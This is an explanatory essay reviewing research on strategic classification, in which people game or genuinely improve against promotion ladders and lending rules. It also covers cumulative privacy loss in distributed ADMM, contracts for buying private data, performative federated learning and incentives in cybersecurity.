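In a single round, the cheaper way to pass always wins. Over many rounds, improvement has an advantage, because skill lasts and a faked score doesn't. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, built this into a ladder of levels with rising cut-offs and rewards. In each round t, a person with true skill x can add improvement a⁺ at a cost of c⁺ per unit and gaming a⁻ at a lower cost of c⁻ per unit. The test registers only the total, x + a⁺ + a⁻. A score that reaches the next level's cut-off brings promotion, one below the current level's cut-off brings relegation, and anything in between leaves the person in place. Skill then changes:

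x(t+1) = γ (x(t) + a⁺(t)) + δ (l(t+1) − 1)

Here γ is the share of skill that a person keeps, l is the level and δ is a boost that grows with each level, as when a student who does well gets more of the teacher's attention. People value a payoff in the next round at β times the same payoff now, where β is between 0 and 1.

A unit of improvement today leaves γ units tomorrow. That saves γc⁺ of effort tomorrow, which is worth βγc⁺ today, so the net effort per unit of improvement is (1 − βγ)c⁺. Huang and colleagues proved that if this exceeds c⁻, the effort per unit of gaming, people never improve, wherever the cut-offs are. Suppose c⁺ is 6 and c⁻ is 4, as in the earlier example. If β and γ are both 0.8, the net effort of improvement is 2.16, and people can prefer it to gaming without any subsidy. If both are 0.5, the net effort is 4.5, so people won't improve without a subsidy.

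People improve only if real improvement takes little enough effort and the cut-offs are set well. If a cut-off is too low, the boost from promotion is enough to keep people above it, so they can game their way up and stay there. At a somewhat higher cut-off, people close to it improve, those further away may game, and those furthest away give up. If it is too high, nobody improves. Without the boost, any ladder can sustain only a limited level of skill, because people with more skill lose more of it each round.

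With the boost, and with high enough rewards and gaming costs, a ladder can bring people to any level of skill through honest effort alone. The ladder in the proof sets each cut-off where the boost exactly offsets the loss of skill, which puts the cut-offs δ/(1 − γ) apart. With the simulations' main settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.8), a ladder like this would need 200 levels to bring people to a skill of 10.

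A numerical search found much shorter ladders. The team took starting skills from FICO scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and searched for the design that best balanced accurate decisions, skill and the cost of rewards. When improving cost 0.8 and gaming cost 0.7, the best ladder had six levels, and people climbed it by improving rather than gaming. When gaming cost 0.4, the best design had only two levels and a very high cut-off, and people still improved. When improving cost 1.5 and gaming cost 0.4, the real cost of improvement was too high for any ladder to work, so people gamed and the designer's payoff fell from about 630 to 108.

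The same three authors added randomness in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026). The test estimates the probability η that a person meets the level's standard. It abstains with probability 4η(1 − η), which is highest when η is 50%, and abstaining leaves the person at their current level. Promotion gives no boost in this model. The paper compares someone who never games with someone who never improves, each doing what benefits them most in the current round.

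If the standards rise in small enough steps, the honest person spends most of the time near the top. The dishonest person stays around the highest level that someone with no skill would still game to reach, and their skill decays to zero. Another theorem gives a step size below which the honest person also does at least as well as the dishonest one in the long run. No such step size exists if gaming is much easier than improving, or if the rewards are very large.

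In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the advantage of improving honestly over gaming grew as the designer divided the same climb into more levels. This was an easy test, because the cost of gaming (0.75) was only 6% lower than the cost of improving (0.80). The team also simulated people who mixed the two at random. When these people improved only occasionally, the decision maker became less accurate, because a little real skill let them reach more levels and cheat there too. The theorems cover only people who think one round ahead. In simulations, a reinforcement learning program that could plan further ahead and combine both kinds of effort still sometimes chose more improvement than gaming, especially when the steps between levels were small.

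### People who do not fit the model

All of these games assume that people know the rule, but in practice people often act on a guess. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, cite evidence that applicants present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) proves that hiding group-specific cut-offs raises people's costs, because they first aim for a public baseline and then adjust when they discover the real cut-off. The increase doesn't affect everyone. If cost is proportional to distance, climbing from 500 to a baseline of 600 and then to a real cut-off of 650 costs the same as going straight to 650. But someone whose real cut-off was 550 has climbed 50 points too far.

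People may also fail to work out their best response, and *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) allows for this. In its model, strategies spread among users and lenders if they do better than the alternatives. Lenders tend to become strict, which forces good borrowers to spend heavily on proving themselves. Better detection of faking reduces this spending, and telling rejected applicants how to qualify can steer them towards improvement. When strict lenders give such advice, behaviour can also cycle. Lenders relax, faking spreads, lenders become strict again and people go back to improving. In the model, faster retraining can leave unqualified users mostly faking, so a lender can't rely on frequent updates to solve the problem. Gaming is therefore a problem even when people aren't perfectly rational, although this doesn't show that real people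 would climb a promotion ladder honestly.

Huang and colleagues found that the ladder can fail when its designer overestimates the people on it. Overestimating how much skill people retain by just 10% reduced the designer's payoff by 82%, and people turned entirely to gaming. Overestimating their patience by 10% reduced the payoff by 33%. Errors in the opposite direction reduced it by less than 1%, so the team recommends assuming that people forget quickly, care little about the future and need a lot of effort to improve. The advice is sensible, but a designer who takes it too far may conclude that no ladder can work.

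The papers cover unequal costs of effort in less depth. The promotion model addresses unequal starting points by requiring that everyone reach the top, whatever their starting skill. But it assumes the same costs for everyone on a given ladder, and the team acknowledges that the system could disadvantage groups with higher costs. The multi-stage paper leaves fairness for later work and notes that skills may fade faster in some groups than in others.

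Alhanouti and Naghizadeh address the problem more directly, though not fully independently, since Naghizadeh co-wrote both of the 2022 papers. In their model, costs can differ between groups, the effects of gaming and improvement are uncertain, and qualified people can act too. They found that if the firm ignores how people will respond, a fairness constraint can equalise decisions but weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Past differences in scores or qualification rates can cause this even when both groups face the same costs. In simulations based on FICO statistics, a firm that anticipated people's responses could meet the same fairness criteria and preserve or even strengthen that incentive. In the 2022 model, anticipating gaming often made things worse for the disadvantaged group, but people in that model could not improve and the firm was under no fairness constraint.

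## Does the same argument cover privacy and other kinds of robustness?

Mingyan Liu has published on fairness, privacy and robustness, but no text in which she connects all three has been found. Her 2022 abstract covers only fairness and gaming, so extending its argument to privacy or other kinds of robustness is an interpretation of her papers. Xueru Zhang came a little closer to connecting the topics while she was Liu's student. Her talk in the University of Notre Dame's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021) covered fairness in one half and privacy in the other, but only the fairness half dealt with long-term effects. In an undated *Research Statement*, Zhang writes that she worked on privacy, security and fairness "separately".

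Her privacy papers clearly support the claim that a guarantee for one round may fail over many, but they give much less support to her explanation that people's responses change the data.

### How privacy loss adds up

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one person's data. An algorithm A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

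P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Algorithms usually provide this protection by adding random noise, which makes their output less accurate.

Zhang, Khalili and Liu (2018), in *Improving the Privacy and Accuracy of ADMM-Based Distributed Algorithms*, studied a network of computers, for instance at different hospitals, that jointly fit one classifier without pooling their records. Each computer fits a classifier to its own records and sends the parameters to its neighbours. It then fits again, with a penalty for moving away from the midpoints between its own last parameters and each neighbour's. The computers repeat this procedure, called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), until their parameters agree.

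The records never leave the hospitals, but every message depends on them. An earlier method limited only what one computer could reveal in one round, but an eavesdropper can combine the messages from all rounds. A limit of 0.1 per round allows a total of 5 after 50 rounds. One person's record could then make a given series of messages e⁵ (about 148) times as likely, which is hardly any protection.

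The 2018 method adds noise and also raises the penalty from round to round. A higher penalty makes each step smaller, so the computers can add more noise in any one round without moving the classifier far off course. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved, each round's contribution to the total privacy loss is divided by that round's penalty. If the penalty in the example rose by 5% a round and the noise setting stayed the same, the total after 50 rounds would be about 1.9 instead of 5, and it would never exceed 2.1. Each computer also keeps its penalties secret. Otherwise, an attacker who saw all the messages and knew every record but one could work out the missing record with high confidence.

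The team tested the method on the records of 45,223 people from the Adult dataset. With suitable settings, it was more accurate and more private than the earlier method, although smaller steps slow training. Other things being equal, halving the number of records at a hospital doubles its bound on privacy loss, so patients of small hospitals get the weakest guarantee. A follow-up by the same group, Recycled ADMM, reuses earlier results so that only half of the updates leak information. Even so, *Differentially Private ADMM for Convex Distributed Learning* (2020), by another team, said that a good balance between privacy and accuracy was still a challenge.

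These results clearly show a one-round guarantee failing over many rounds, but nobody in the 2018 model responds to anything. The records stay the same throughout, and the privacy loss builds up only because the computers keep using them. A real feedback loop could arise if cautious people abandoned a service that leaks their data, just as some speakers abandon speech recognition software. Zhang notes that privacy concerns deter people from sharing data and leave too little of it to build accurate models.

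### Paying people for their data

*Contract Design for Purchasing Private Data Using a Biased Differentially Private Algorithm*, which Khalili, Zhang and Liu first presented in 2019, models a market in which people do choose whether to sell their data. *Designing Contracts for Trading Private and Heterogeneous Data* gives a fuller version of the model. A buyer wants to know the sum of several people's numbers, each between 0 and 1, to a given accuracy. A trusted broker collects the numbers, computes a noisy answer and passes on the payments. People sell only if the payment covers their privacy cost. In the simplest case, that cost is their privacy loss ε times v, the value they put on each unit of loss.

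The usual method adds noise that averages zero, and everyone loses the same amount of privacy. The new method first pulls each number part of the way towards ½. If the broker keeps a fraction a of someone's number d, it uses

a × d + (1 − a) / 2

and the person's privacy loss is a divided by the scale of the noise. At a = 0 the person reveals nothing. This biases the answer, but the broker can then add less noise and protect some people more than others. In the paper's example, the buyer accepts a mean squared error of ¼, seller 1 values privacy at 1 and seller 2 values it at 2:

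| Contract | Seller 1's privacy loss | Seller 2's privacy loss | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual noise | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| New method, equal losses | 2.45 | 2.45 | 7.35 |
| New method, lowest total cost | 3.79 | 1.26 | 6.32 |

The cheapest contract saves the buyer a quarter of the price. According to the paper's abstract, sellers lose less privacy, but under this contract seller 1 loses more than with the usual noise. In the model, the payment compensates seller 1 for that loss. In practice, people may put a low price on their privacy because they need the money, and then the poorest would give up the most. Khalili and colleagues link the contract that gives sellers equal privacy losses to the fairness principle in the EU's data protection law. This connects fairness with privacy, though only within a single sale.

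Sellers may also exaggerate how much they value privacy. If losses have to be equal, the broker prevents this by paying everyone as if they had the highest possible valuation. Under the lowest-cost rule, a seller who reports a higher valuation gives up less privacy, and the payments are set so that sellers do best by reporting honestly. In a simulation with ten sellers, the lowest-cost rule was the cheapest for the buyer. In a second simulation, the usual noise was cheaper than either new contract, which the paper attributes to smaller differences between the sellers. But the second simulation only divides the range of valuations by ten. Under the paper's formulas, that divides every payment by ten and can't change which option is cheapest, so either the description leaves something out or the result is a mistake.

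The contracts reflect Liu's interest in incentives, because the designer has to foresee how people will respond to the terms. They have no feedback loop. Each person sells once, and the data are assumed to be genuine.

### Models that change their own data

*Performative Federated Learning* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2023), which Liu co-wrote, comes closest to extending her argument. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or banks, train a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the results. The paper's opening and Liu's talk both describe speech recognition users who quit and people who game a decision. A model is "performative" if using it changes the data it later receives, and robustness here means handling that change.

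Training aims for a stable model, which is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Write θ for the model's parameters, pᵢ for client i's share of the population, Dᵢ(θ) for the distribution of that client's data once model θ is in use, and ℓ for the loss on a data point Z. The stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ pᵢ E[ℓ(θ; Z)], with Z drawn from Dᵢ(θ*)

Suppose the model is a single guess θ and the data centre on 10 + 0.9θ. If the first guess is 0, retraining gives 10, then 19, then 27.1, and the guess eventually settles at 100, because 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. The factor 0.9 is the data's sensitivity to the model. If it were 1 or more, the guess would grow for ever.

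Jin and colleagues proved that if the clients' average sensitivity is below μ/L, there is exactly one stable model and repeated retraining reaches it. Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and L limits how fast its slope can change. Above that threshold, retraining can diverge. Their algorithm, P-FedAvg, approaches the stable model at a rate of O(1/T), so doubling the training steps roughly halves the bound on the expected squared distance. The rate holds even if only some clients take part in each round. The proof applies only to losses with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

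A stable model need not be the most accurate one, and neither stability nor accuracy guarantees fairness. Suppose that two equally large clients have data centred on 10 + 0.8θ and 10 + θ. The stable guess is still 100, and the data then centre on 90 and 110, so the guess is off by 10 for both. A guess of 50 would be exactly right for the first client and off by 10 for the second. That would halve the average squared error but leave all of it with the second client, and retraining would move the guess away from 50.

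Jin and colleagues defend the stable model as the natural outcome when neither side knows the other's aims and each reacts to the other's last move. They also show that it is close to the best model if sensitivity is low. In *ProFL* (2024), Zheng, Xie and colleagues, including Zhang, aim directly for the best model and allow for noisy or contaminated data. The guarantee in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) still depends on sensitivity staying below a threshold. The 2023 paper's credit experiment used real loan records, but the team drew the sensitivities at random from 0.9 to 1.1 instead of measuring them, which leaves the same gap as in the fairness models.

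The model also leaves out part of the opening example because each client's share pᵢ is fixed. A group of speakers who quit can change the data within a client but can't reduce that client's weight in training. P-FedAvg also doesn't include differential privacy. If it did, and every round used the same people's data, each step towards the stable model would add to their privacy loss.

### Attacks on a fixed model

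In much of machine learning, robustness means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Liu co-authored several studies of them with Chaowei Xiao, then a doctoral student at Michigan. In such studies, researchers mostly attack a model that has already been trained and measure how often it fails or how well a defence detects the attack.

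These studies fit the argument poorly. Attackers respond to the model on purpose, much as applicants game a lending rule, but the altered images don't normally become the next model's training data, and the attack doesn't change a population that the model will meet again. The tests are closer to the one-time fairness checks that Liu criticises. A defence that stops today's attacks may fail once attackers have studied it, so by her reasoning researchers should test defences over several rounds of attack and repair. That is a reason to extend the research, but the existing studies don't provide evidence for her argument.

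### Incentives in cybersecurity

Liu's work on cybersecurity applies the same reasoning about incentives to firms instead of loan applicants. She told Michigan Engineering that she studies how one firm's security spending affects others, and how cyber insurance or software audits can influence that spending. Firms tend to spend too little because they benefit from one another's precautions, and insurance can make this worse because an insured firm has less to lose from an attack. Zhang describes a remedy that she, Khalili and Liu designed, in which firms with better security pay lower premiums. The full title of Liu's 2021 book, *Embracing Risk*, includes the phrase "incentive mechanism for cybersecurity" as a description of cyber insurance. This approach works only if the insurer can measure security. QuadMetrics, a company that Liu co-founded and that FICO bought in 2016, developed security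 ratings that major insurers now use, according to Michigan Engineering. Firms can game a rating too, if improving what it measures is cheaper than improving their security.

### Zhang's wider version

Zhang, now at Ohio State University, applied the approach to people and AI systems in general in a 2025 talk, *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*. Her slides express the feedback loop as

Pₜ₊₁ ∼ 𝕋ₜ(Pₜ, fₜ)

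where Pₜ is the population at time t, fₜ is the model in use, and 𝕋ₜ describes how the two together produce the next population. Her examples include people in Colombia who manipulated their data to qualify for welfare, and a theory of option pricing that came to fit the market because traders adopted it.

Zhang divides safety into four parts: training should withstand noisy or manipulated data, deployment should withstand changing conditions, the system should be in line with social values, and its effects on people's behaviour should be desirable. Privacy is not one of the four. One of her research aims is to examine the long-term impact of short-term safety assurance, and Liu asks the same question about fairness. The slides set out an agenda but report no results.
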